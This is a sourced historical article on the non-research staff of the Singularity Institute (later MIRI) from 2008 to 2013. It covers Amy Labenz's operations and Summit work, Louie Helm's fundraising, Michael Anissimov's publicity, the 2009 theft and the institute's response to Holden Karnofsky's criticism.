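# Operations, fundraising and media staff at the Singularity Institute, 2008–2013

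## What the institute was, and how its staff changed in 2008 and 2009

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit that worked on the dangers of machines smarter than people. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013. In the years before then, three people ran much of its work outside research. Amy Willey Labenz was chief operating officer and produced the Singularity Summit, the institute's yearly public conference on AI and future technology. Louie Helm was director of development (fundraising) and later deputy director. Michael Anissimov was media director and handled publicity.

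Anissimov had been connected to the institute since its early volunteer days. Labenz joined as an intern in September 2009. That year, the institute changed leaders and lost the equivalent of more than a fifth of its annual budget to theft.

### Origins, money and supporters

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute on 27 July 2000. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the purpose stated in the institute's Form 990, the yearly public tax filing of a US nonprofit: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly AI" was the institute's term for smarter-than-human AI whose goals are safe for people. In 2007 the institute rewrote the statement, keeping the aim of safe AI and adding the aims of supporting new research and fostering a community of researchers around the subject. It kept that wording through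 2009.

The institute relied on volunteers in its early years. It appointed a volunteer coordinator in September 2002 and set up a mailing list for them a month later. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told readers of another mailing list that the institute needed an executive director, and in March 2004 the institute announced that Tyler Emerson had taken the job. During Emerson's five years, the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, held the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University in May 2006, and gained the investor Peter Thiel's backing.

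Thiel's support began with a matching challenge, a fundraiser in which a large donor promises to match other people's gifts up to a fixed sum. He matched $100,000 of donations between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, and joined the institute's board of advisers shortly before the challenge closed.

*SIAI* (2011), a review of the institute's tax filings by a LessWrong reader with no tie to it, found that Thiel and several other large donors supplied most of its revenue, rather than the broad base of small donors the reader had expected. In 2007 three men gave a total of $323,000: Thiel $125,000, Robert F. Zahra Jr $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Between 2002 and 2009 the institute spent more than it took in only in 2008, when it seems to have drawn on the previous year's surplus. Its reserves would not have covered a full year of spending. The reader was sympathetic, finishing the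 review persuaded to donate, but the figures come from the institute's own filings.

Much of the institute's effort went into finding more supporters. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, argued in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) that a team to work on Friendly AI would need at least a few million dollars a year and a supply of gifted, altruistic mathematicians. Until very recently, he wrote, the institute had had neither the money nor enough interested people, so it had spent most of its time on what he called movement-building: the Summit, online communities and popular writing. Muehlhauser was defending the institute against a critic and had not worked there in 2009, so this is partly a justification after the fact, but it does explain why a research institute needed conference organisers and a media director.

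The Summit reached people who might never have read a technical paper on AI. Admission was free until 2008, when the institute began charging for registration and accepting sponsorship. Speakers in 2009 included Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who spoke on the mathematics of beauty and creativity.

LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, drew a narrower and more committed audience. Yudkowsky started it in February 2009 with essays he had written for an earlier blog, Overcoming Bias. In its list of accomplishments for 2009, which Timelines quotes, the institute called the forum "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and noted that many participants in its Visiting Fellows Program had first heard of the institute there. The programme brought people to the Bay Area to work on the institute's projects. Salamon (2009) recounted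 in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* that fifteen LessWrong readers had shared a big house in Santa Clara in the summer of 2009 under the institute's auspices. That December the institute began taking fellows on a rolling basis.

### A new president

Emerson left in early 2009, and on 16 February Michael Vassar announced himself as the institute's president. Timelines lists no executive director between Emerson's departure and Muehlhauser's appointment in November 2011, so for well over two years the institute had a president but formally no one in the post that Yudkowsky had asked for in 2003.

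The handover also affected research. In 2008 the institute gave a grant to help start OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research, ran its work on the project, and a Google programme funded eleven interns there that summer. After Emerson left, the institute made OpenCog a lower priority, and Goertzel stepped down as director of research in 2010.

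The institute's administrative work grew in 2009, and there was no obvious person to run it. That year the institute launched LessWrong, housed its summer visitors, set up the fellows programme and held the Summit in New York, across the country from its office. The timeline's staff entries show no operations or compliance officer before December. The institute also had no strategic plan. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser recalled spending more than a hundred hours on its first one as an intern, which dates it to 2011. When GiveWell (2011) interviewed the staff in February 2011, the institute still named only four full-time employees.

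Publicity was thinly staffed too. In its July press release for the New York Summit, the Singularity Institute (2009) listed Vassar, its president, as the contact, with a telephone number. The institute had a media director by then, though it is not unusual for the president of a tiny charity to answer calls about a conference. Vassar also represented the institute to possible donors. By June 2010 GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had received several requests for its opinion on giving to the institute. The staff member who replied in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) knew of the institute's work only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and conversation with Vassar.

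### Anissimov's route to media director

Anissimov had been involved with the institute longer than either leader. In 2003 he spoke as an institute volunteer at Transvision, a conference on enhancing human abilities through technology, held that year at Yale University. This detail comes from *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the organisation. On 7 April 2004, a month after Emerson's appointment, the institute announced Anissimov as its advocacy director. In early 2009 it hired him as media director.

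The timeline's editors cannot tell whether he left in between and came back or simply changed positions. Their word "hired" suggests a return, though it would also fit a move from unpaid advocacy into a paid job. The institute continued its publicity work in those years. In 2007 it started an outreach blog and a series of interviews, and put an introductory video on YouTube. The entries for these projects don't list who was responsible, so they don't establish whether he worked there continuously for the five years.

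Anissimov's 2009 title is better supported, since the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) still calls him media director. His work also included co-organising the Summit every year from 2009 to 2012, according to Anissimov, Grognor and PeerInfinity in *Michael Anissimov*, a short biographical page on LessWrong. Anissimov is the page's first listed writer, so the claim is partly his own. Research staff and other staff were not strictly separate in an organisation of this size, and he also co-wrote a paper with four others on forecasting the effects of AI, which was presented at a European philosophy conference in July 2009.

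### The 2009 theft

According to its Form 990 for the year, the institute discovered in November 2009, a month after the New York Summit, that a contractor had stolen $118,803 from it. The loss was equal to about 22 per cent of the year's budget of $541,080.

The first police report put the loss at $51,000, less than half of what the institute later told the tax authorities. LessWrong readers who found the report suspected that the theft had turned out to be larger than the institute first thought. That is a reasonable guess, but the institute does not seem to have explained the difference.

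Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, raised the theft in May 2012, two and a half years after its discovery, in a long criticism of the institute, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky 2012). He argued that a theft so large relative to the budget should not happen in so small an organisation, and that it pointed to "a major failure of hiring and/or internal controls". He added that he had seen no satisfactory public statement from the institute about what had happened or where the legal case stood. A LessWrong user reposted the relevant passage in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*.

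Muehlhauser conceded that Karnofsky was right to be concerned, and in a few sentences gave the fullest account of the theft that the institute had yet published. Two former employees had stolen $118,000. Earlier in 2012 the institute had won stipulated judgments (court judgments on terms both sides agree to) that required them to repay everything they had taken. It had so far recovered several thousand dollars. Muehlhauser also said that the institute had since tightened its financial controls.

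Muehlhauser's account does not quite match the tax filing. He wrote of two employees, while the filing mentions one contractor, and Timelines repeats both descriptions without choosing between them. Muehlhauser is probably more reliable on the number, because he was writing after the judgments and the institute may not have known of a second person when it filed. It is harder to say whether the two were employees or contractors. The distinction matters legally on a tax form, so the institute had reason to be careful, and Muehlhauser may have used "employees" loosely. Both accounts put the theft in 2009, but neither gives the month when it began.

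### From intern to compliance officer

Labenz had started as an intern in September 2009, about two months before the theft came to light. According to Timelines, she uncovered it herself, and the institute made her its chief compliance officer in December, partly for that reason. A compliance officer makes sure that an organisation follows the law and its own rules.

Labenz told the timeline's author about the discovery in a private communication. That is the only source cited in the September entry, which has her finding the theft during her internship. The December entry, on her appointment, also cites the institute's list of accomplishments for 2009, but does not separate what the list supports from what she supplied. Neither Karnofsky nor Muehlhauser mentions who found the theft. Her appointment is therefore fairly well established, but the evidence that she discovered the theft is mainly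 her own account. The timing supports that account, since the institute gave her a compliance post, either new or existing, within weeks of the discovery. She held it until April 2010, when the institute promoted her to chief operating officer.

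## Running the Summit, raising money and dealing with the press, 2010 to October 2011

Labenz was promoted to chief operating officer and became executive producer of the Singularity Summit in 2010. Timelines takes both titles from the private communication in which she described uncovering the theft, but other sources support them. The staff whom Karnofsky interviewed for GiveWell in February 2011 named her as chief operating officer, and she checked his notes and sent him figures for the institute's income. In December 2012 the Singularity Institute thanked "Summit organizer Amy Willey", the name she then used. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity where she later became head of events, lists both jobs and a law degree from New York University on its staff page.

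### The 2010 and 2011 Summits

The 2010 Summit was held in San Francisco on 14 and 15 August. The institute's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) reports over 600 attendees and 22 speakers. The speakers included the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, the magician and debunker James Randi, and Irene Pepperberg, known for studying intelligence in parrots. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind that year, also spoke.

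The 2010 Summit was probably smaller than the 2009 Summit in New York, where Forbes (2009) counted more than 800 people. Brandon Reinhart, the LessWrong reader who reviewed the institute's tax filings in *SIAI*, had heard that 2010 was the largest Summit so far, but that is hard to reconcile with the institute's own figure.

The conference returned to New York on 15 and 16 October 2011 and drew more than 900 people, according to the year-end appeal that Helm posted as Louie (2011). Kurzweil and Thiel spoke again, and other speakers included the economist Tyler Cowen, the physicist Max Tegmark and the neuroscientist Christof Koch. Ken Jennings, the quiz champion who had lost to IBM's Watson computer at *Jeopardy!* that February, also spoke, as did David Ferrucci, who had led the Watson project.

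For each Summit, the staff had to bring together twenty or more speakers over two days, sell tickets, find sponsors and record the talks. Reinhart estimated that the recordings reached hundreds of thousands of viewers online. From 2009 the event alternated between New York and the Bay Area, so every other year the staff had to organise it from across the country. Between the start of 2010 and July 2011 the institute also held smaller Summits in Australia and Salt Lake City. It is unclear how Labenz shared this work with Anissimov, who describes himself as a co-organiser for the same years.

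The Summit was better at attracting well-known people than at winning their support for the institute. In a June 2010 post, Karnofsky told GiveWell readers that he would attend but did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. Eight months later he told the staff that many impressive people spoke at the Summit but few explicitly endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out. In reply, they named Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They said Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had found none. Karnofsky had not known about Tallinn and said that talking with him might help change his own mind. But both men were donors, and neither was the kind of AI researcher whose agreement Karnofsky was looking for.

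### What the 2011 Summit brought in

In December 2011 the Singularity Institute (2011) announced that the Summit had raised over $300,000. A third came from Tallinn, a third from other donors during or immediately after the event, and a third from ticket sales. Yet in February the staff had told Karnofsky that the Summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive".

The two statements are about different years and probably measure different things. In February the staff could only have meant the 2010 Summit and earlier ones, and they were probably comparing the conference's income from tickets and sponsors with its running costs. The December figure is money raised, with no mention of costs, and two-thirds of it was gifts.

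Tickets for the 2011 Summit yielded about $100,000. Reinhart found that the 2007 Summit had cost $101,577 and that costs had gone up every year, so ticket sales alone probably did not cover the 2011 event. Sponsorship, which the December announcement leaves out, may have closed the gap. If it did, the conference roughly broke even and the institute had about $200,000 in gifts left for other work. Without the 2011 costs, this is only an estimate.

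Ticket income of $100,000 is surprisingly low for 900 people. It comes to about $110 each, while a weekend ticket in 2009 had cost $498. Many attendees must have paid a reduced price or nothing, unless the institute had already deducted some costs from the ticket figure.

It is also uncertain how much of the giving the Summit caused. Tallinn was already a donor and had paid for part of a fundraiser the previous winter, so he might well have given anyway. The Summit is more likely to have caused gifts from people who first met the staff in New York, but the institute did not say how many of the other donors were new.

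### Helm and the matching challenges

The earliest dated evidence of Helm's work for the institute is from 21 December 2010, when, according to Timelines, he announced the Tallinn–Evans Singularity Challenge on its blog. It is uncertain when he became director of development, because Timelines has no entry for his hiring and the fundraising notices of the next twelve months do not give him a title. He was not among the full-time employees the staff listed for Karnofsky in February 2011. By December he was one of seven staff, and the institute described his work as donor relations, fundraising, recruiting and operations, with some contributions to research articles.

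The challenge ran until 20 January 2011. Tallinn and Edwin Evans, the head of a mobile software start-up, offered to match up to $125,000 in gifts. Donors reached the limit, and MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) put the combined total at $250,000. That was about half the institute's annual spending at the time.

A match increases a charity's income only if the backers would otherwise have kept some of their money, or if the offer persuades other people to give more. The institute did not say what Tallinn and Evans would have done if donors had fallen short. Small gifts also helped the institute keep its legal status as a public charity. A US nonprofit must get enough of its income from the general public to keep that status, and a few very large donors can push that share too low. The institute's share was running low, so each small gift also allowed it to accept more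 from its main supporters.

In February, a few weeks after the challenge closed, Karnofsky asked the staff whether substantially more funding would lead to substantially more activity. They said they had no immediate plans for more. They were thinking about better living and working space, and Vassar wanted money for a panel of experts to review research on subjects such as nutrition, possibly outside the institute. The groundwork and the team for a project to build Friendly AI did not yet exist. Karnofsky took this to mean the institute had no room for more funding. In January 2012 he added on GiveWell's blog that the institute's representatives had since implied the opposite but had shown no interest in explaining this to him in detail.

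By July the institute was nevertheless asking for another $125,000. MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) offered to match donations until 31 August, with money from nineteen named backers instead of two. They included Zahra and Cartmell (both major donors in 2007), the software company Quixey, a LessWrong user known as Clippy, and Helm. Donors with questions were to telephone Labenz, the chief operating officer.

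The appeal listed plans for the coming year, including the New York Summit, three chapters for an academic book, a simpler website and a document on open research problems in Friendly AI, without giving the cost of any. A donor who had read the February interview could see that the institute now wanted more money, but not what an extra $125,000 would pay for. When the interview came up again in the comments on Helm's year-end appeal, one commenter dismissed it as outdated and unrepresentative and recommended Reinhart's review instead.

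Donors met the summer target two days early, near midnight on 29 August, and MIRI's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011) again gave the total as $250,000. Much of the money seems to have come late. In the LessWrong discussion, *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success* (2011), one donor recalled that less than $30,000 had been raised about two weeks earlier. The donor wondered whether the jump had followed Yudkowsky's announcement of new chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his online fan fiction. This was a guess, but several of the institute's larger donors later said they had first come across the institute through the story.

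Helm also sought smaller donations. In a comment under Reinhart's review, he offered to organise anyone who wanted to help raise money and asked readers to join the institute's page on Causes, a fundraising service linked to Facebook. The page had raised $9,606.01, which put the institute at roughly 350th among the site's most popular causes. Helm suggested that someone publicly track its rise in the rankings to make giving more like following a race. Another reader soon reported that the total had passed $10,000. The amounts were tiny compared with a single gift from Thiel or Tallinn, but they came from the wider public whose support the institute needed.

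### Anissimov and the press

Anissimov did some of his advocacy for the institute and some under his own name. He had started a blog, Accelerating Future, in 2006. In *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise*, the podcaster Socrates (2010) credited it with over six million visits, or more than 100,000 a month. A later biography of Anissimov on World Transformed similarly gives the blog more than 100,000 separate visitors a month, though both figures probably came from him. In 2010 he was also North American fundraising director for the Lifeboat Foundation, another nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival. This outside work may explain why he, like Helm, was missing from the February 2011 list of full-time employees.

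His interview with Socrates came out on 30 June 2010, six weeks before the San Francisco Summit. In it he discussed the conference and his belief that the singularity, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence, was the biggest challenge facing humanity.

The World Transformed biography lists nine outlets that covered the institute while he was media director, and independent evidence supports five of them. *Forbes* reported on the 2009 Summit, and Timelines cites a *Popular Science* article from the same week. Reinhart links to Summit coverage in *Popular Mechanics* and *TIME*, and the Wikipedia article copied in *Singularity Institute* cites an NPR story by Martin Kaste. *The New York Times*, *Scientific American*, *GQ* and *Playboy* may well have covered the institute too, but the biography is the only evidence here.

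It is harder to tell how much of this coverage Anissimov obtained. The biography credits it to his "tenure" but doesn't say that he arranged it, and in 2009 the institute had listed Vassar as its press contact. The Summit was also newsworthy in its own right, with Kurzweil and Thiel on stage. The biography that Socrates published in 2010 was more modest, mentioning informal conversations with reporters at *The New York Times*, *New Scientist*, the *Financial Times* and *The Guardian*. Some of the attention was unflattering. *Revenge of the nerds*, The Independent's report from the 2010 Summit, asked in its headline whether futurists were leading people towards a "nerdocalypse".

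The World Transformed biography also says that Anissimov co-created the concept for the Summit in 2005, at the age of 21. No other account mentions him in that role. The institute's own history of the conference names the institute, Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders, and Timelines credits the launch to Emerson's leadership. Anissimov had been the institute's advocacy director since 2004, so he could easily have taken part in early discussions and helped to think of the conference without being one of its founders. But the 2010 biography did not include the claim, which remains unconfirmed.

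Anissimov's most persistent critics wrote for The New Atlantis, a journal sceptical of transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. Its website has fifteen posts tagged with his name. One concerned his answer to the science fiction writer Charles Stross, who doubted that a singularity would happen and suggested that there might be reasons to regulate AI research heavily. Anissimov replied that he and his allies were "willing to do whatever it takes, within reason, to get a positive Singularity", and that if one country shut them down, they would go to another. The New Atlantis called this "the logic of crusading totalitarianism". It argued that people who consider a goal absolutely necessary will count almost anything as reasonable, so the words "within reason" set no limit. That is a fair worry about any cause with such high stakes, but threatening to move a research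 project abroad is far from totalitarianism. The post was still poor public relations, because Anissimov wrote "we" on his personal blog and readers knew that he was the institute's media director.

He did reply to another of the journal's criticisms. Malicious software had infected his blog's server, and The New Atlantis had used this to mock his confidence about controlling far more complex technology. Anissimov wrote that he didn't "know jack about viruses", and joked that the journal would next treat the infection as proof that a singularity would never happen, then added that it already had done so. The New Atlantis's writer denied making that argument. The point was that nobody could guarantee how very complex software would behave, and that a man who campaigned for "friendly" AI ought to know something about computer security.

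The institute would have agreed with much of this, since it existed because it thought safe AI was a hard, unsolved problem. The writer's other complaint was more damaging to a media director. Anissimov had removed a critical comment, then his own joke and finally the whole post, without telling readers. The New Atlantis was not neutral, but it kept a copy of the original post and published it.

### Salaries, spending and income

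The institute did all this on a small budget, which the staff put at around $500,000 a year. In February 2011 they told Karnofsky that Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, Vassar $60,000, Labenz $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. The fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month, mostly for room, board and small stipends. Together, these salaries and the programme took up roughly $400,000 of the yearly budget.

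They estimated the previous year's income at between $500,000 and $700,000, of which Thiel had given $250,000, or between a third and a half. Karnofsky published these figures, which came from a conversation, as rough estimates. Labenz later sent him a more exact figure for 2009, gross receipts of $631,794. She expected the 2010 total to be higher.

Reinhart found in the tax filings that donations had grown steadily, with a marked rise from 2006, when large donors began to give. The Lifeboat Foundation (2008) reported that the institute had raised over $500,000 in 2007. Labenz's figure for 2009 was therefore at most about a quarter higher, which is respectable but not dramatic growth across a financial crisis. From 2007 the Summit provided a second source of income. Over the same years the officers' total pay fell from its 2006 peak, and Reinhart concluded that more of the money was going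 into programmes.

The large donors also gained a say in how the institute spent its money. The board's membership changed after the 2009 theft, and by 2011, according to a commenter under Reinhart's review, it consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major recent donors. Board members could check the institute's bank accounts online at any time and reviewed the transactions at monthly meetings. In December 2011, after two matching challenges and the New York Summit, those accounts held about $500,000, which the institute estimated would almost cover the next year if it hired no more researchers.

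## Reorganisation under a new executive director, November 2011 to November 2012

Luke Muehlhauser became executive director in November 2011, seven months after arriving as an intern. Vassar had already left to help start a medical company but kept the title of president until January. The institute listed seven staff in a summary that December: Muehlhauser, Labenz, Helm, Anissimov, Yudkowsky, Salamon and the researcher Carl Shulman. Payroll was about $350,000 a year. The institute had roughly $500,000 in the bank and thought this would not quite last the year, so it must have expected to spend at least $150,000 on things other than salaries.

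Helm had also joined the payroll recently. In a comment under Karnofsky's May 2012 post, Muehlhauser wrote that Helm was appointed director of development in September 2011, the same month Muehlhauser became a research fellow. Muehlhauser said in his video Q&A that Helm had done significant volunteer work for the institute before then, which would explain why Helm was already announcing a fundraiser in December 2010.

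Muehlhauser also took over a plan that he had helped to write. The announcement, *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), thanked him and Helm in particular, although Vassar signed the plan's opening letter. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) set four priorities for 2011–2012:

- research for a public audience
- outreach, education and fundraising
- a better-run organisation
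- the Singularity Summit

The plan did not assign these to anyone. In practice, Helm took on much of the fundraising and the organisational repairs, Labenz the Summit, and Anissimov the website and publicity. Other people did most of the research. Some of the detailed goals, such as redesigning the website or publishing a conflict-of-interest policy, were easier to check than others, such as "Encourage improvements in critical thinking in the wider world".

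Supporters kept telling Muehlhauser that they had no idea what the institute was doing, so he began to publish monthly reports. The first was *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012); the institute later added its new name to the old titles. These reports are the best evidence of who did what, but Muehlhauser wrote them partly to reassure donors, and they describe tasks more often than results.

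### Helm: donors, advertising and accounts

In December 2011 Helm finished a new donor database, with custom code that automatically imported payments from PayPal, Google Checkout and other services. With it, the staff could see more clearly who their supporters were and thank them more easily. In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Muehlhauser listed the database and a larger advertising grant from Google among the achievements of 2012, though both dated from December 2011.

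Google gives nonprofits free advertising through its AdWords service, and the institute's allowance rose from $10,000 to $40,000 a month. According to a February 2014 post Helm wrote for MIRI, he and Kevin Fischer, who joined the board in January 2012, adjusted the advertisements over several months until they had used the full $10,000 three months in a row. That qualified the institute for a higher tier, which Google has since closed to newcomers. Helm wrote that the institute opened the account in late 2011, but it probably did so earlier, because it already had the larger allowance by December. He and Fischer also did much of the work as volunteers, and Helm's time as a volunteer had ended by September.

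The grant was nominally worth $480,000 a year, nearly as much as the institute's whole budget, but Helm acknowledged that its practical value was far smaller. In the six months before his post, the advertisements brought the site about 250,000 visitors, two-thirds of its traffic. About 5,000 of them read a research paper and 500 signed up for the newsletter. Another 100 applied to attend research workshops, but none had yet proved qualified.

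Helm put the cost at $16 per newsletter subscriber and called that "pretty bad". But by his other figures, six months of advertising was worth about $240,000, or nearly $500 per subscriber, if the institute used most of its allowance. Perhaps he counted only the advertisements aimed at the newsletter. The institute paid nothing for the advertisements and spent only the hundred or so hours that he and Fischer had put into them over the years.

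The monthly newsletter began in July 2012. Helm signed the first issue (MIRI, 2012) as director of development, and Helm's author page on the institute's blog includes several later ones. Each issue was to feature a donor. MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) featured Robin Powell, who had given $200 a month since August 2004. Powell's total of a little over $20,000 was the eighth-largest among the institute's publicly listed donors, which shows how steeply donation totals dropped below Thiel and Tallinn.

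The institute met or exceeded its fundraising targets. According to MIRI, a winter appeal with a goal of $100,000 had raised $143,048.84 by 20 February 2012. For July the institute had $150,000 in matching money. Donors had given $70,000 when the LessWrong post *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012) went up, and they reached the full amount on the evening of 29 July, two days early. With the match, the drive raised $300,000, more than either of the previous year's challenges. Some of that may have gone to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a training organisation that the institute was spinning off, because donors could earmark their gifts and the matching money for it. At about the same time, Muehlhauser told LessWrong readers that fundraising had been a challenge. One donor had never paid a $46,000 pledge, despite repeated reminders.

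Helm also spent January on book-keeping and accounting, as described in MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012), and added legal and tax matters in February. On his advice, the institute decided to give most of its work, measured in hours, to volunteers and hourly contractors. According to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, February 2012* (2012), this would give core staff time for work only they could do and involve more of the institute's supporters. That summer the institute hired Ioven Fables, who had worked on the business side of technology, to help with operations and development.

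The new arrangement depended on organising volunteers better. Until then most of them had worked alone with a staff member, and the institute could not easily measure what they did. In the autumn it moved them to Youtopia, an online platform that awarded points for completed tasks and let volunteers compare their scores. Malo Bourgon, a project manager, promoted the platform in MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012), saying that the institute had hundreds of hours of work each month that it could not afford to pay for. It is unclear how much of the programme was Helm's work and how much was Bourgon's. In July, before the move to Youtopia, Muehlhauser had estimated that volunteers were doing two to five times as much work per month as in the previous few years. The wide range suggests that he was guessing.

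### Anissimov: the website and the institute's critics

Anissimov's main job was the institute's new website. He and Muehlhauser settled its strategy and design in December 2011 and worked through several versions with a designer. According to Timelines, the site moved to its new address, singularity.org, in the second half of June 2012. It had a reorganised research section, for which staff and helpers had checked every reference by hand, and a page with the institute's policies and its tax forms back to 2000. A year earlier, donors who wanted to understand the institute's finances had relied on Reinhart's review.

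He also wrote personal thank-you notes to hundreds of past donors. By the end of January he had thanked everyone who gave in 2011, and the institute invited anyone he had missed to write to him. In February he put all the past Summit videos on YouTube. He launched a separate Summit website in April. According to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012), he was also designing the newsletter that month and still working on an annual report begun in December.

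Most of this was production work, and the reports contain little about his dealings with journalists. The clearest example is in MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012), which announced a press kit for the coming Summit and named Anissimov as the press contact, a role Vassar had in 2009.

Late in 2012 Anissimov answered two critics on his blog, and the Singularity Institute summarised both replies in its December newsletter. The biologist P.Z. Myers had dismissed whole brain emulation, the idea of scanning a brain and running a working copy of it on a computer: "It won't work. It can't." Anissimov agreed with Myers about scanning a living brain with current technology, but said other scanning methods were possible. That was a reasonable reply to the claim that emulation can't work, though it did not show that any of them would.

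Kevin Kelly, a bestselling technology writer, had made a more serious objection four years earlier. He argued that even a very intelligent machine could not rush research that depends on slow natural processes. To learn whether a treatment extends human life, for example, researchers must wait for processes in living cells to finish. Anissimov replied that a superhuman intelligence would have better insight, could break a problem into parts and could run huge numbers of experiments faster and in parallel. Running experiments in parallel does not shorten any one of them, so his reply depends mainly on insight making the slow experiments unnecessary. Still, Anissimov was now engaging with a strong critic on the substance of the institute's ideas, which he had not always done with The New Atlantis.

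### Labenz and the 2012 Summit

Labenz spent December 2011 preparing for a Summit ten months away. Work on the previous one had effectively begun in May 2011, five months before the event, which left too little time to secure certain speakers and some kinds of press coverage. This time, with Muehlhauser's help and a larger budget, she had a team of professionals and ten confirmed speakers by the end of the year. The speakers included Kurzweil, Thiel, the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, the animal welfare and autism advocate Temple Grandin, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate, joined the programme later. Labenz was also arranging a possible European Summit, but the financing fell through.

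The 2012 Singularity Summit took place at the Masonic Auditorium in San Francisco on 13 and 14 October. In early August a two-day ticket cost $635, and the price was about to rise. Later that month 33rd Square's *Excitement Building For The 2012 Singularity Summit* (2012), a blog post that reads like the institute's publicity, predicted more than 800 attendees. The institute later reported over 600 attendees.

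Attendance was about a third lower than in New York the year before. The city probably explains much of the difference, because the 2010 Summit, also in San Francisco, had drawn over 600 as well. But the earlier start, the hired professionals and the well-known speakers do not seem to have attracted a larger audience than Labenz drew in 2010.

Muehlhauser called it the institute's "most professional and exciting Summit yet". The programme left more time for conversation between talks, and many people told him, unprompted, that it was the best Summit so far, though those who approached him were probably the more satisfied attendees. The BBC, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Verge* were among the outlets that covered the event. The institute did not report the event's income or costs in its November newsletter, so it is unclear whether the professionals brought in enough money to cover their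 cost.

### Karnofsky's criticism and Muehlhauser's reply

Karnofsky published his criticism in May 2012, midway through these changes. It became the most-upvoted article in LessWrong's history, according to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*. GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute, and Karnofsky argued that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than donating. Part of his case concerned AI, and the rest concerned the institute's competence, including the 2009 theft among other issues.

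Karnofsky thought that the staff and their supporters believed themselves unusually rational without the achievements to prove it. He suspected that this made them too quick to dismiss people who disagreed and too selective in hiring. He also complained that the institute avoided tests of its performance. In the passage reposted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, he welcomed the strategic plan and monthly reports as gains in transparency. But he could find no clear measures by which the institute was willing to be judged, apart from basic tasks such as designing a new website and vague ones such as publishing more papers. The institute existed to make AI safe, but it seemed to him to spend most of its time on other things, including LessWrong posts and rationality training.

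Karnofsky described Muehlhauser, the executive director, and Helm, the development director, as a step forward in their interest in transparency and in testing their own rationality. He is the most independent source on Helm's work, though he cautioned that the new leadership had been in place too briefly for him to judge it with confidence.

Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, told Karnofsky that he agreed with much of this, "especially re: past organizational competence", and Karnofsky counted the admission in the institute's favour. In the comments, Muehlhauser wrote that when he became director and telephoned the institute's advisers, most of them said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He added that he had no management experience and had solved almost every problem by reading what experts recommended, consulting people who had solved it before and following their advice, much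 of which was in *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*.

Yudkowsky replied that the improvements had required more money than the institute had in earlier years. Muehlhauser disagreed, pointing out that many had cost very little, and less than some earlier spending, such as flats in Berkeley for visiting fellows. Yudkowsky then explained that he had meant only that steady funding had kept the institute going until it could hire Muehlhauser. He had known that he could not run it himself, and the people he hoped would do so had not succeeded.

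Money was probably not the main obstacle. One commenter who knew the old fellows programme recalled that its internal scoring system gave points for writing conference papers and for popularity on LessWrong, but none for administrative work except cleaning the house and giving people lifts. An organisation that rewarded its recruits this way was unlikely to find a good administrator among them. Another commenter, who had watched several other charities grow, thought the institute's slow progress was normal.

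Some of the repairs were older. Muehlhauser gave Labenz most of the credit for consolidating the bank accounts and having three or four people check them regularly. In December 2011 the institute had also begun to train Jesse Liptrap, a long-standing donor from outside the staff, as its unpaid treasurer. These are sensible defences against another theft, and they answer that part of Karnofsky's criticism fairly well.

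Muehlhauser replied in full in July 2012, and at the end of the month he went through the strategic plan goal by goal. The plan had nine goals for financial and organisational transparency. The institute had met six, including policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowing and officers' pay. A policy on keeping records was in progress. Muehlhauser had dropped the goal of five independent board members because he thought a smaller board worked faster, a questionable choice for an organisation being criticised for weak oversight.

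The last of the nine was an outside audit. A LessWrong reader reported that a friend studying accounting would never give to a charity without one. Muehlhauser answered that an outside accountant already prepared the tax filings, but that the institute had to hire a book-keeper to put its records in order before they could be audited. He was interviewing candidates and offered to set aside any donations marked for the purpose. Yudkowsky added that charities were not expected to have audits until donations reached $2 million a year, and that the institute had recently passed an audit by the tax authorities. The institute's donations were well below that level, so the lack of an outside audit was not scandalous, but it had suffered a large theft, and its books were still not ready for an audit after more than six months of work by Helm and others.

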